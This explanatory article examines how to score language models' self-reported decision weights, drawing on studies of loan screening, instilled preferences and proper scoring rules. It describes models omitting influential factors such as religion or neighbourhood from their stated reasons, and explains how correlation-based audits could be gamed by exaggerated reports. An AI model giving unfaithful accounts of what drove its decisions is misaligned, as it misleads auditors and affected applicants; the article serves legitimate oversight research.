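# Scoring How Accurately AI Models Report the Factors Behind Their Decisions

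## What self-reported decision weights are and how they can be wrong

A self-reported decision weight is a number that a language model gives when asked how heavily it weighed one factor in a decision. Researchers have tested language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, on tasks such as screening job candidates and approving loans. A factor, which some studies call an attribute, is any feature of the input that may influence the decision, such as an applicant's income. The size of the weight is how much the model says the factor counted, and the sign is whether it counted in favour or against. An auditor can compare these weights with the model's observed decisions.

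A reported weight is the number a model gives when asked how heavily it weighted a factor in a decision. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models to imagine, for instance, that they were the film spy Jason Bourne choosing between two central vacuum systems, which differed in suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration. Instead of choosing, the model had to state "how heavily you believe you weighted each of the five dimensions", from -100 to 100, and return only those five numbers. A model that could see its own choice might infer the weights from that choice.

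An overseer, meaning anyone who has to answer for the model's decisions, has practical reasons to want these numbers. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) points out that operators may use the factors a model names to monitor it, diagnose its errors and decide which outputs to escalate. Asking the model also takes less work than testing it, because one question replaces dozens of test decisions. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) explains that those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. Otherwise a lender could cite an innocuous factor when the real reason was a protected characteristic, such as race or age. A lender that copies its reasons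 from the model's own account is relying on that account being true.

Models can also explain their decisions in ordinary prose, and most research on the honesty of their explanations has studied this form. A paragraph that mentions income and debt doesn't show how much each counted, and a reader has to guess which input field a phrase like "overall financial stability" refers to. Pawar and colleagues compared free wording with a fixed list of factor names and found that the top three factors changed much less between repeated queries when the model used the fixed list. Their measure of this change fell from 0.929 to 0.235 on one task and from 0.858 to 0.240 on another. Consistent answers give an auditor something definite to test, although a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Plunkett and colleagues point out that studies of prose reasoning usually test whether a model mentions its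 influences unprompted, whereas a request for weights tests whether it can report them when asked.

A self-reported weight, such as -70 for debt, describes how a factor influenced the model's decision. It also differs from stated confidence, such as 95% that an applicant will default, which is about the applicant and can be checked against later payments. A model can be right about the default and still misreport what led it to that conclusion.

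### What to compare the report with

To check a report, an auditor needs a reference to score it against. One candidate is the revealed weight, which the auditor estimates from the model's actual choices.

Take a model that screens loan applications on five factors. Its revealed weights are income +90, debt -70, savings +50, job tenure +30 and age -20. More income helps an applicant, more debt hurts, and so does being older, though less. To see where such numbers come from, suppose the auditor shows the model two applications at a time, A and B, and asks which to approve. For each factor the auditor takes the difference between A and B and divides it by the factor's full range, so that 1 stands for the widest possible gap and 0 for no gap. Logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, then assumes that these differences add up:

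log-odds of choosing A = 9 × income gap - 7 × debt gap + 5 × savings gap + 3 × tenure gap - 2 × age gap

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds that the model picks A, so 0 means an even chance and positive values favour A. Here, ten points of weight equal one unit of log-odds. If A's income is higher than B's by a quarter of the range and the two applications are otherwise alike, the log-odds are 2.25 and the model picks A about 90.5% of the time. If A is also older than B by half the range, the log-odds drop to 1.25 and the model picks A 77.7% of the time.

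The auditor doesn't know the multipliers 9, -7, 5, 3 and -2, and estimates them with a regression, which takes a record of choices and finds the multipliers that would have made those choices most probable. Plunkett and colleagues used 50 or 100 choices for each kind of decision. The method can also be applied to people. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) fits the same kind of regression to choices between two clinical options made by language models and by 25 physicians.

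Such simple sums describe a language model's choices fairly well, at least on simple problems. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave eight model configurations choices between two options, each graded low, medium or high on four attributes. Regressions fitted to one set of problems predicted 80.4% of the choices on another. But when the models named the most important attribute behind a choice, it was the one with the most weight in the regression only 61.0% of the time. Some of that gap comes from near-ties between attributes, where either answer would be defensible. Disagreement was much rarer when one attribute clearly dominated, but it still occurred.

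The other main candidate for a reference is the counterfactual effect, which is how much the model's output changes when an auditor alters or removes one factor and keeps the rest the same. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in mortgage lending in *Hidden in the Reasons*. They gave four small open models 8,373 real applications, each in two versions with identical finances. One version had neighbourhood data from a tract with a large minority population, and the other had data from a mostly White tract of similar relative income. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Meta's Llama-3.1-8B denied about 55% of the applications in the minority version and 34% in the White version, a difference of 20.6 percentage points. Only the neighbourhood data differed between the versions, so it must account for the gap.

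A revealed weight summarises a policy over many decisions, while a counterfactual effect belongs to a particular decision or set of decisions, so the same weight can go with different effects. In the loan example, where age has a weight of -20, ageing applicant A by half the range lowered the chance of approval by almost 13 percentage points. Had A's income been higher by the entire range, the same change in age, with the same weight, would have lowered it by less than a tenth of a point, because the income gap would already have almost settled the decision. Self-reports can also be compared with other references. For example, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the factors that went into it, to assess models' self-explanations.

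### Four kinds of error, four reports

Suppose an auditor asks the loan model for its decision weights, and it answers in the same units as the revealed weights. The table compares four possible answers with the revealed weights.

| | Income | Debt | Savings | Job tenure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights | +90 | -70 | +50 | +30 | -20 |
| Halved report | +45 | -35 | +25 | +15 | -10 |
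| Sign-flipped report | +90 | -70 | +50 | +30 | +20 |
| Omitting report | +90 | -70 | +50 | +30 | 0 |
| Noisy report | +60 | -70 | +70 | +10 | -40 |

A scale error makes every weight too small or too large by the same factor. The halved report has this error, but the ratios between its weights are still correct, so income still counts four and a half times as much as age. Scale errors are easy to make because a scale from -100 to 100 has no natural unit. A model with perfectly accurate information about its priorities could still answer 45 where the auditor expected 90, because nobody told it what 90 means. The example avoids this problem by assuming shared units, but a real audit has to deal with it.

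A sign error is a report that a factor counted in favour when it counted against, or the reverse. The sign-flipped report makes this error on age. It gives the exact size of the weight, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the lender favours older applicants.

An omission is a factor, such as age, that influenced the decision but that the model leaves out or reports as zero. Omissions are well documented in models' written reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, varying one characteristic at a time to find those that changed decisions without being cited as reasons. Gender did so in five of the models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but where the religious detail changed the decision, only 12.4% of its responses cited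 religion. In one pair of applications that were identical except for that detail, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

A model's report can omit a factor because the auditor gave it no way to name that factor. The models that Agarwal and colleagues tested had to pick their reasons for denial from nine standard codes, such as credit history, collateral and insufficient cash. No code named the neighbourhood, so the closest option for reporting its influence was "other". Anyone who asks for weights on a fixed list of factors runs the same risk, and can avoid this by including the factors that ought not to affect the decision.

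Invention is the opposite fault, in which the model reports that a factor influenced its decision when it did not. None of the four reports contains an invention, since all five factors really do affect the loan model's choices. An example would be a sixth number, such as +40 for an applicant's education, when education made no difference. Freedman and Toni looked for something close to this by including attributes such as "packaging symmetry" and "label border thickness" in descriptions of drugs. Models named these as the decisive attribute in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases. This is only partly reassuring, because label borders are an implausible reason for choosing a drug. A model would more plausibly invent a factor that sounds like a good reason, and this does the most harm when the invented factor replaces one the model has omitted.

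The noisy report is harder to classify. It includes every factor with the correct sign, but multiplying all its weights by the same number would not correct them. The weight for income is too low, the weights for savings and age are too large in magnitude, and the weight for job tenure is a third of its true value. Only the weight for debt is exact. The ranking is also wrong, with savings above income. Many real reports probably look more like this one than like the more easily classified ones above.

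### Why the age weight matters most to some readers

Age has the smallest weight of the five, but it is the first one to check for age discrimination because US credit law restricts how lenders may use age. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender with a statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor but may not count it against applicants aged 62 or over. A lender that judges applications case by case may consider age only to assess another relevant factor, such as whether retirement income will support the loan. Both kinds of lender may favour applicants aged 62 or over.

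Under that rule, a lender may not give applicants over 62 a weight of -20, but it may give them a weight of +20. A weight of 0 means the lender ignores age. The sign-flipped and omitting reports are each exactly right on four of the five factors, yet both would persuade the overseer that there was nothing to investigate. The halved report is wrong about every factor and the noisy one about four, but both keep the minus sign on age, which would prompt a closer look.

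A recent change in the law makes accurate reports of decision weights more important. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published in April, ended liability under the Act for disparate impact, which covers neutral policies that have unequal results. Age remains a prohibited ground, but unequal approval rates alone are no longer enough to show a violation. An overseer must now establish whether the lender took age into account, directly or through a stand-in chosen for that purpose. A truthful report of the age weight would be direct evidence on that question.

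### From errors to scores

To measure how good a report is overall, rather than only list its errors, an auditor needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns a report and the facts into a number. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, uses a rain forecast to explain how a reasonable-looking formula can reward exaggeration. The formula gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to whatever happens: p if it rains, 1 - p if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% expects a score of 0.58 from reporting 70% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) but 0.70 from reporting 100%. The quadratic score, or Brier score, is instead a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. Under this rule, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%.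 A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Different scores can rank the same reports differently. Shanklin and colleagues show that any one of three established measures of whether an explanation is faithful to a model can rank two explanations in the opposite order from the other two measures. There are four competing views of what makes a report of weights good. On the correlation view, a report is good if its weights rise and fall with the revealed weights. On the error view, it is good if its numbers are close to the reference, as measured by a proper scoring rule. On the decisive-factors view, it is good if it names the factors that determined the decision. On the predictive view, it is good to the extent that it helps an observer predict what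 the model will do next.

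## The view that correlation with revealed weights is the right test

Most studies that ask people or language models for numerical weights use Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, to summarise how well the answers match behaviour. For revealed weights x and reported weights y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is

r = Σ(x - x̄)(y - ȳ) / √(Σ(x - x̄)² × Σ(y - ȳ)²)

The correlation is 1 if the reported weights rise in a straight line with the revealed ones, 0 if there is no linear relation, and -1 if they fall in a straight line as the revealed weights rise. The loan model's halved report scores 1, because halving every weight leaves the points on a straight line.

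On the correlation view, that is the right result. The reporting scale has no natural unit, and the model's choices don't supply one. Regression estimates how large the weights are relative to the randomness in the choices. If the loan model's weights were all twice as large and its choices also contained twice as much randomness, it would approve the same applications equally often, and the regression would return the same multipliers. The scale is even less constrained if a model always takes the option with the higher weighted total, because weights of +80 and -40 then lead to the same choices as +40 and -20. Choices therefore determine the weights only up to a common multiple. A score that marked down the halved report would penalise the model for using a different scale, when its behaviour can't show which scale is correct.

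Correlation also has two practical advantages. A report unrelated to the choices should score about 0 on average, whatever units it uses, which gives experimenters a clear baseline. Psychologists have long used correlation to test how well people know their own weights, so researchers can compare a model's result with a person's.

### Experiments with instilled weights

A model could score well by guessing that most people like large, quiet flats, if its choices also follow that assumption. Plunkett and colleagues designed their main experiment to rule this out. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make, such as Macbeth choosing between condos or Thor between refrigerators. Each character always chose the option with the higher total across five weighted attributes. The researchers drew the weights at random from -100 to +100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer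 low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which in this case contained the choices but never the weights. Next, they gave each model 50 new choices per character and estimated its revealed weights. These correlated with the original random weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had largely worked. The researchers asked each model for its reported weights ten times per character, in separate conversations with no earlier choices in view, and averaged the answers.

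The reported weights correlated with the revealed weights at r = .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models without fine-tuning answered the same questions, their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' revealed weights at only .10 and -.01. General knowledge about condos and refrigerators therefore explains very little of the result.

Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report their weights. They used the correct weights for half of the characters as training data, tested the models on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to .74 and .75. Training on the original characters also improved reports about 100 new characters. No weights had been instilled for these, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions, for instance about which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation for these native weights rose from .46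 to .71 in GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 in GPT-4o-mini. Native weights are closer to what an overseer would ask about, but easier to guess, since common sense can shape both the choice and the report.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of open models whose internal workings outsiders can inspect. They again trained the models only on the choices of 100 characters, not on reports. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make good decisions well before it gave good reports. At an early checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, the revealed weights correlated with the instilled ones at 0.82 but with the model's own reports at only about 0.25. By a later checkpoint, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second, which the researchers call faithfulness, had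 risen to 0.83.

This delay may not occur in all models. Google's Gemma-4 31B didn't show it. In each training run, its reports either improved along with its decisions or stayed poor. The Qwen3 model also avoided the early slump when the researchers let it reason before answering, so the low score may partly reflect having to answer immediately.

The smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, ended up with faithfulness below zero, which is worse than guessing. They too had learned to choose well, with correlations of around 0.9 with the instilled weights. The researchers don't know why their reports were so poor, but suspect that these models store the preferences in late layers, where the parts of the model that produce verbal reports can't access them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, its reports became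 markedly more accurate than when they trained all 40. The negative scores support using correlation as a test, because r makes it obvious when a model gets most of the directions backwards.

### Whether a high correlation reflects self-knowledge

A model could report its weights correctly without drawing on whatever drives its decisions. It might have learned a description of its preferences separately, as a person can repeat a true story about themselves that they heard from someone else. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for evidence of a closer link between the reports and the decisions.

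They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on the choices of one new character. One model in each pair started from the early checkpoint and the other from the late one. Both chose well, but the correlation between reports and choices was below 0.3 for the early-checkpoint models and above 0.9 for the late-checkpoint models. The new training sat in an adapter, a small set of parameters added to the model. The researchers turned each adapter up gradually from off to fully on and estimated how much each part of it contributed to the model's decisions and to its reports. They then measured how similar the two patterns were, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

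The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate group, the adapter's contribution peaked at layer 38 for both reports and decisions. In the inaccurate group, it peaked at layer 38 for reports but at layer 49 for decisions. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as inaccurate ones to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

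This is the best evidence so far that a high correlation can reflect a real connection between decision and report, but it is evidence about groups. The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so a low score doesn't show that a particular model is a poor reporter. Across the 100 characters within the early checkpoint, similarity and faithfulness were only weakly related (r = 0.197). The main experiment also compared very good reporters with very bad ones, so it provides little evidence about a model at .74, whose reports might be mostly right and still reverse a factor that matters.

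### How people compare

The comparison with people draws on research that began decades before language models. In these studies, often called policy capturing, a person judges a series of cases and then states how heavily each cue counted. The researchers use regression to estimate statistical weights from the judgments, then compare them with the stated weights. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, trace this approach to work by Paul Slovic and others around 1970. Early researchers disagreed about how well people understand their own decisions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded in 1977 that people couldn't accurately report what had influenced them, while John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective versus statistical importance weights*, found strong evidence that people are aware of their own cognitive processes.

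One problem with the older studies is that they assumed everyone weighs all the factors and adds them up. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found that only 40% of their participants chose this way. Many others used shortcuts, such as deciding by a single factor. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. The researchers fitted several models of choice to each person, then asked how much each attribute had counted and, in separate questions, in which direction. The average correlation per person between reported and revealed weights was .80 in one study of homes, .86 in another and .57 for films. The average prediction by 147 decision scientists for the homes result was .44.

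Morris and colleagues also tested whether people were just inferring their weights from their own choices. They showed each person's choices to a stranger, who earned a bonus for working out the weights. The strangers' correlations averaged .17 lower for homes and .25 lower for films. People therefore seem to know something about their decisions that an observer can't see, although the researchers don't rule out explanations other than introspection, such as memories of earlier choices.

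Some of the high human scores come from easy cases. About half the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, and they could score close to 1 by naming it. Without them, the averages for homes fall to .75 and .82. Plunkett and colleagues put the best human correlation at about .80 and describe their trained models as similar. The .86 in the second home study is higher, but the trained models did better than people choosing films.

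Cash and Oppenheimer report lower figures. In their Knowledge of Weights task, people chose among three homes at a time and then divided 100% among six attributes according to how much each had counted. The average correlation was .54 on the first day and .53 when they repeated the task a day or two later. The correlation was similar for choices of jobs, colleges and romantic partners, but .39 for songs. In *Worth the Weight*, a later study using this task, 436 people and several language models chose between homes. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices less well than people's did, but GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as people or better.

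These correlations look comparable because they share a symbol, but researchers calculate them in different ways.

| Study | Who reports | What each correlation covers | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o, before and after report training | All the weights of all the characters, pooled | .54, .74 |
| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3 32B, early and late in training | Five weights of one character, averaged over characters | .25, .83 |
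| Morris and colleagues | People choosing homes (two studies) and films | Nine weights of one person, averaged over people | .80, .86, .57 |
| Cash and Oppenheimer | People choosing homes, on two occasions | One factor across all the people, averaged over factors | .54, .53 |

Morris and colleagues measure whether a person knows which attributes matter more to them and which matter less, whereas Cash and Oppenheimer measure whether people who care more about commuting than other people do also report caring more. Someone who knew their priorities perfectly but used the percentages in an unusual way would do well on the first measure and could lower the second.

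The correlation also depends on how the data are transformed beforehand. Cash and Oppenheimer (2023) reported correlations of .65 and .68 in *Evaluating Metacognition in Subjective, Multi-attribute Choice*, an earlier poster on the same home-buying study. For the later figures of .54 and .53, they first applied a logarithmic transformation because percentages that must add up to 100 aren't independent of each other.

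Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't score 1 on this task. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who used exactly the weights they had stated, and the correlation was only .59 to .65, because 14 choices give a rough estimate of anyone's weights. Real people scored significantly lower than the simulated ones on correlation in only one of four domains. They scored significantly worse in all four on two other measures, the distance between the weights and how often the two sets of weights predicted different choices. Correlation was therefore the least sensitive of the three measures to imperfect self-knowledge. Because the ceiling is below 1, a correlation of .54 may be close to it in one experiment and far below it in another, which weakens the claim that r allows a direct comparison with people.

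### Errors that the experiments could not detect

The model experiments measured how accurately a model could put numbers on factors that someone else had listed. Plunkett and colleagues named all five factors in the prompt and dropped any reply that left one out or added another. Atkinson and colleagues excluded replies whose factor names didn't match the list exactly. A model that would never have mentioned ceiling height in its own explanation still had to give a number for it, even if that number was 0. A correlation of .74 is therefore no evidence that the model would mention every important factor unprompted.

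At least in the second experiment, the test also couldn't detect errors of scale. Atkinson and colleagues rescaled each character's revealed weights so that the largest had a size of 100, then calculated r separately for each character. Either step would have hidden the error in a report whose numbers were all too small by the same factor.

Calculating r separately for each decision also hides a more serious error. The formula subtracts the average from each list, so adding the same amount to every reported weight changes nothing. Take the halved report on loans and add 25 to each number:

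| | Income | Debt | Savings | Job tenure | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed weights | +90 | -70 | +50 | +30 | -20 |
| Shifted report | +70 | -10 | +50 | +40 | +15 |

The correlation is still exactly 1, but the reported weights now describe a lender that favours older applicants and barely penalises debt. Pooling all the characters, as Plunkett and colleagues did, gives some protection, because the correlation would then miss only a shift common to every decision. An auditor of a single loan model has only one set of weights, so pooling isn't possible.

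Five numbers are also too few for a reliable correlation. If the revealed and reported weights were unrelated and normally distributed, r would still exceed .5 about one time in five. Averaging over 100 characters solves this for a research paper, but an auditor with one model and five factors can't do the same. Asking the model again would make its answers less noisy, but the correlation would still be based on only five factors.

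### How many signs are wrong at r = .74

Many studies of self-reported weights aren't designed to detect when a model or person gets the direction of a factor wrong. Cash and Oppenheimer's percentages have no sign. Freedman and Toni, who compare the top-ranked attributes instead of using correlation, also asked models to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, then added the sign themselves according to which option was better on that attribute. Plunkett et al. and Atkinson et al. asked for signed weights, so their models could make sign errors, but both papers summarise the results as correlations and don't report how many signs were wrong.

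A correlation does allow a rough estimate. If revealed and reported weights both average zero and follow a joint normal distribution, then

probability that the signs match = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

We can see why by plotting each pair of weights as a point on a plane, using coordinates in which every direction from the centre is equally likely. One line through the centre separates positive from negative revealed weights, and another does the same for reported weights. The angle between the two lines is arccos(r). The signs disagree when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which together cover a share arccos(r)/π of all directions, or equivalently 1/2 - arcsin(r)/π.

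At a correlation of 0, half of the signs are wrong. At .54, GPT-4o's score before report training, about 32% are wrong, and at .74, its score afterwards, 23.5% are still wrong. Reducing this to 5% would require a correlation of almost .99.

These figures are rough. Plunkett and colleagues drew the instilled weights uniformly between -100 and +100, whereas a normal distribution puts more of them near zero, where signs are easiest to get wrong. If the revealed weights are also uniform and the errors in the reports are normal, the share of wrong signs at r = .74 falls to about 20%. Some of those would be mistakes in the revealed weights, which are also estimates. Plunkett and colleagues have made their data public, so the wrong signs could be counted directly, which would be better than using either figure.

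### Small weights and the zero point

Sign errors are concentrated in factors that hardly matter, which is the obvious defence of correlation. Under the same assumptions, a factor whose revealed weight is one standard deviation from zero has about a 14% chance of a wrong sign at r = .74, well below the overall rate. The table gives this chance for each factor in the loan example, assuming that the model reports its weights as accurately as each correlation implies and that weights in general are spread evenly between -100 and +100.

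| Factor (revealed weight) | r = .54 | r = .74 | r = .90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (+90) | 16% | 4% | 0.1% |
| Debt (-70) | 22% | 9% | 0.6% |
| Savings (+50) | 29% | 17% | 4% |
| Job tenure (+30) | 37% | 28% | 14% |
| Age (-20) | 41% | 35% | 24% |

The top rows are reassuring for someone who wants to know what mostly drives the model's decisions. At a correlation of .74, the model would rarely get the direction of income's or debt's effect wrong. The bottom row matters more for someone checking for age discrimination. Even a correlation of .90, higher than any in the table comparing the studies, leaves about a one in four chance that the report gets the direction of age's effect wrong. Factors that a lender is not supposed to use may well have small weights, especially if the developer has tried to remove their influence. Getting the direction of a small weight wrong barely lowers the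 correlation, and the sign-flipped report on loans still correlates with the revealed weights at .96.

The argument from missing units is stronger, but it isn't enough to justify using correlation. A fair test should ignore the scale of the weights, which choices can't determine, but not the zero point, which they can. Whatever the units, a factor with zero weight has no effect on which option the model prefers, and factors with positive and negative weights have opposite effects. Correlation within a single decision type ignores both the scale and the zero point, so the shifted report gets a perfect score.

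Pooling has the opposite fault, because it penalises some differences in scale that a test should ignore under the missing-units argument. If Macbeth's weights had all been half as large, he would have made the same choices between condos, so the models couldn't have learned from the training examples how large his weights were compared with Thor's. A model that knew the proportions between each character's weights perfectly could still score lower for using a larger scale for one character than for another.

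The auditor can fix the zero point by not subtracting the averages, which turns the formula into cosine similarity. Scaling all the reported weights equally doesn't change this score, but adding the same amount to each one does. The shifted report therefore drops from 1 to .83, and the halved report keeps its perfect score. The sign-flipped report still gets .95 because age is a small part of the total, so an auditor who cares about the direction of a particular factor has to check its sign separately.

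## The view that reports should be scored by their error, with a proper scoring rule

Correlation ignores scale because a reported weight, such as +90, has no natural unit. On the error view, the auditor should avoid this problem by asking how likely the model's answer would be to change if the applicant had a different age, rather than how heavily age counted. The reply is a probability, which the auditor can check by changing the age and running the model again. If the model replies 10% and its answer changes 40% of the time, the report is wrong by 30 percentage points, whatever scale the model would have used for weights.

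Weather forecasters have long scored answers of this kind. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing scores tempted forecasters into "hedging" or "playing the system", that is, forecasting something other than what they expected. The Brier score was designed to avoid influencing the forecaster in any undesirable way. The original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible ones. These scores are twice as large as those from the modern version for yes-or-no events.

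### Why squared error elicits the mean

A model may be unsure how much a factor matters. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to the possibility that changing an applicant's age never affects its decision, and a 20% probability to the possibility that it does so half the time. The model has to report one number, and the best number depends on how the auditor penalises errors.

Let Y be the rate that the auditor will measure, μ the average of the model's belief about Y, and p the reported number. The error p - Y equals (p - μ) + (μ - Y). Squaring this and averaging over the model's belief gives

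E[(p - Y)²] = (p - μ)² + 2(p - μ) × E[μ - Y] + E[(μ - Y)²]

The middle term is zero because the mean of Y is μ. The last term is the variance of Y, which doesn't depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest only when p = μ. In the example, μ is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A report of 0.10 has an expected penalty of 0.04, and a report of 0 has an expected penalty of 0.05.

Absolute error, the distance between report and measurement, gives a different answer. It is smallest in expectation when the model reports the median of its belief, which here is 0. A report of 0 has an expected absolute error of 0.10, against 0.16 for a report of 0.10. An auditor who used absolute error would therefore encourage a model to leave out age even if it thinks age might well matter.

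Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows how badly such a mismatch can distort a comparison. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knew the process that generated the prices and always forecast the true mean. Another always forecast 0.05. The first had a much lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the second had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). Gneiting concludes that evaluators must either tell forecasters the scoring formula in advance or name the quantity they want and use a score that fits it. Plunkett and colleagues ask how heavily the model believes it weighted each factor, without giving it a scoring formula or specifying which quantity to report.

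Some quantities have no fitting score. Gneiting calls a quantity elicitable if some score makes it the unique best report, a term he credits to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008). Means and medians are elicitable, but variance is not. If two beliefs have the same value of an elicitable quantity, any mixture of them must have that value too. A model certain that a factor's effect is 0 and a model certain that it is 1 both have a variance of 0, but an even mixture of their beliefs has a variance of 0.25. An auditor therefore can't find out how unsure a model is by scoring its report of the variance alone, and would have to ask for something else, such as an interval.

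Squared error is one of many scores that encourage truthful reports of a probability. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised the proper rules for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, and Gneiting and Raftery later extended the result to general outcomes. Their paper, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005), proves the general result, which links every proper rule to a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line when plotted against the true probability. Truthful reporting maximises the expected score if each line touches the curve of expected scores for truthful reports where the true probability equals the report, and never rises above that curve. This is possible only if the curve is convex.

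### Why correlation is not a proper score

Correlation isn't strictly proper, even for quantities with clear units. It ignores shifts and changes of scale, so a truthful report gets the same score as infinitely many false ones. If altering each of five factors changes the answer at rates of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, a report of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7 correlates perfectly with those rates, although it implies that every factor usually changes the answer when altered.

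When the model is unsure, a false report can even score better than the honest one. Suppose the model considers two possibilities equally likely. The table shows how often altering each factor would change its decisions.

| | Income | Debt | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| If income dominates | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| If no factor matters much | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 25% | 20% |

A model that reports the averages has an expected correlation of .31. Raising its figure for debt from 25% to 50% increases the expected correlation to .50. Correlation standardises the differences within each possibility, so debt's lead of 10 points in one counts as much as income's lead of 60 points in the other. Squared error preserves the sizes of these differences, so the averages remain the best report. A higher correlation therefore isn't always evidence of a more honest report. This doesn't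 mean that the models in the correlation studies distorted their answers, since nobody had rewarded them for a high correlation.

### Splitting the error into parts

Forecasters still use correlation, but as one part of a larger error. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split a mean squared error into the difference between the averages, the two variances and the covariance, which measures how far two sets of numbers vary together. For reported numbers p and measured numbers y, with averages p̄ and ȳ and standard deviations s_p and s_y,

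mean squared error = (p̄ - ȳ)² + s_p² + s_y² - 2 × covariance

*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) gives a short proof of an equivalent version:

mean squared error = (p̄ - ȳ)² + (s_p - s_y)² + 2 × s_p × s_y × (1 - r)

The three terms measure errors of shift, spread and correlation. A correlation score reflects only the last of these errors. The table applies the formula to three of the reports on the loan model, again assuming that the model and the auditor use the same units.

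| Report | Shift | Spread | Correlation | Total error | r | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 64 | 776 | 0 | 840 | 1 | .79 |
| Shifted | 289 | 776 | 0 | 1,065 | 1 | .74 |
| Sign-flipped | 64 | 9 | 247 | 320 | .96 | .95 |

The last column is the concordance correlation coefficient, which the statistician Lawrence Lin introduced in 1989 to test whether two methods of measurement agree. It puts the shift and the spread into the denominator:

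concordance = 2 × covariance / (s_p² + s_y² + (p̄ - ȳ)²)

It equals 1 only if every reported number matches the measured one, so it is a useful replacement for r when the units are real. It also penalizes the shifted report, which r does not. When the units are arbitrary, it unfairly penalizes the halved report, for the reason given under the correlation view.

Concordance isn't a proper score either. A model that is unsure about many factors should give cautious numbers close to the average, which vary less than the measured values. If such honest reports have a correlation of .74 with the measured values, their concordance is only .71. The model could raise it to .74 by exaggerating every difference from the average until its numbers varied as much as the measured values, even though this would increase its squared error.

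### The Counterfactual Brier Score

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, apply squared error to language models' reports about their own decisions. The model answers a question and gives each of m factors a number p from 0 to 1. The auditor then replaces one factor at a time, n times each, and leaves the rest of the input alone. The share of replacements that change the answer is the factor's flip rate, D. The normalised score is

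Counterfactual Brier Score = 1 - (1/m) × Σ(p - D)²

A perfect match scores 1, and the worst possible report scores 0.

The measured flip rate D is only an estimate of Δ, the rate over all the replacements that the auditor might have drawn. As long as D is right on average, the derivation for squared error applies to each factor:

E[(p - D)²] = (p - Δ)² + Δ(1 - Δ)/n

The last term is measurement noise, which the report can't change, so the true flip rates are the unique best report. The proof assumes that the auditor chooses which factors to check independently of the report, since a model could otherwise avoid checks by reporting low numbers. Zhang and colleagues made three replacements per factor, so noise lowers the score by at most 0.083 on average, and a model that knew all its flip rates exactly would have an expected score of at least 0.917.

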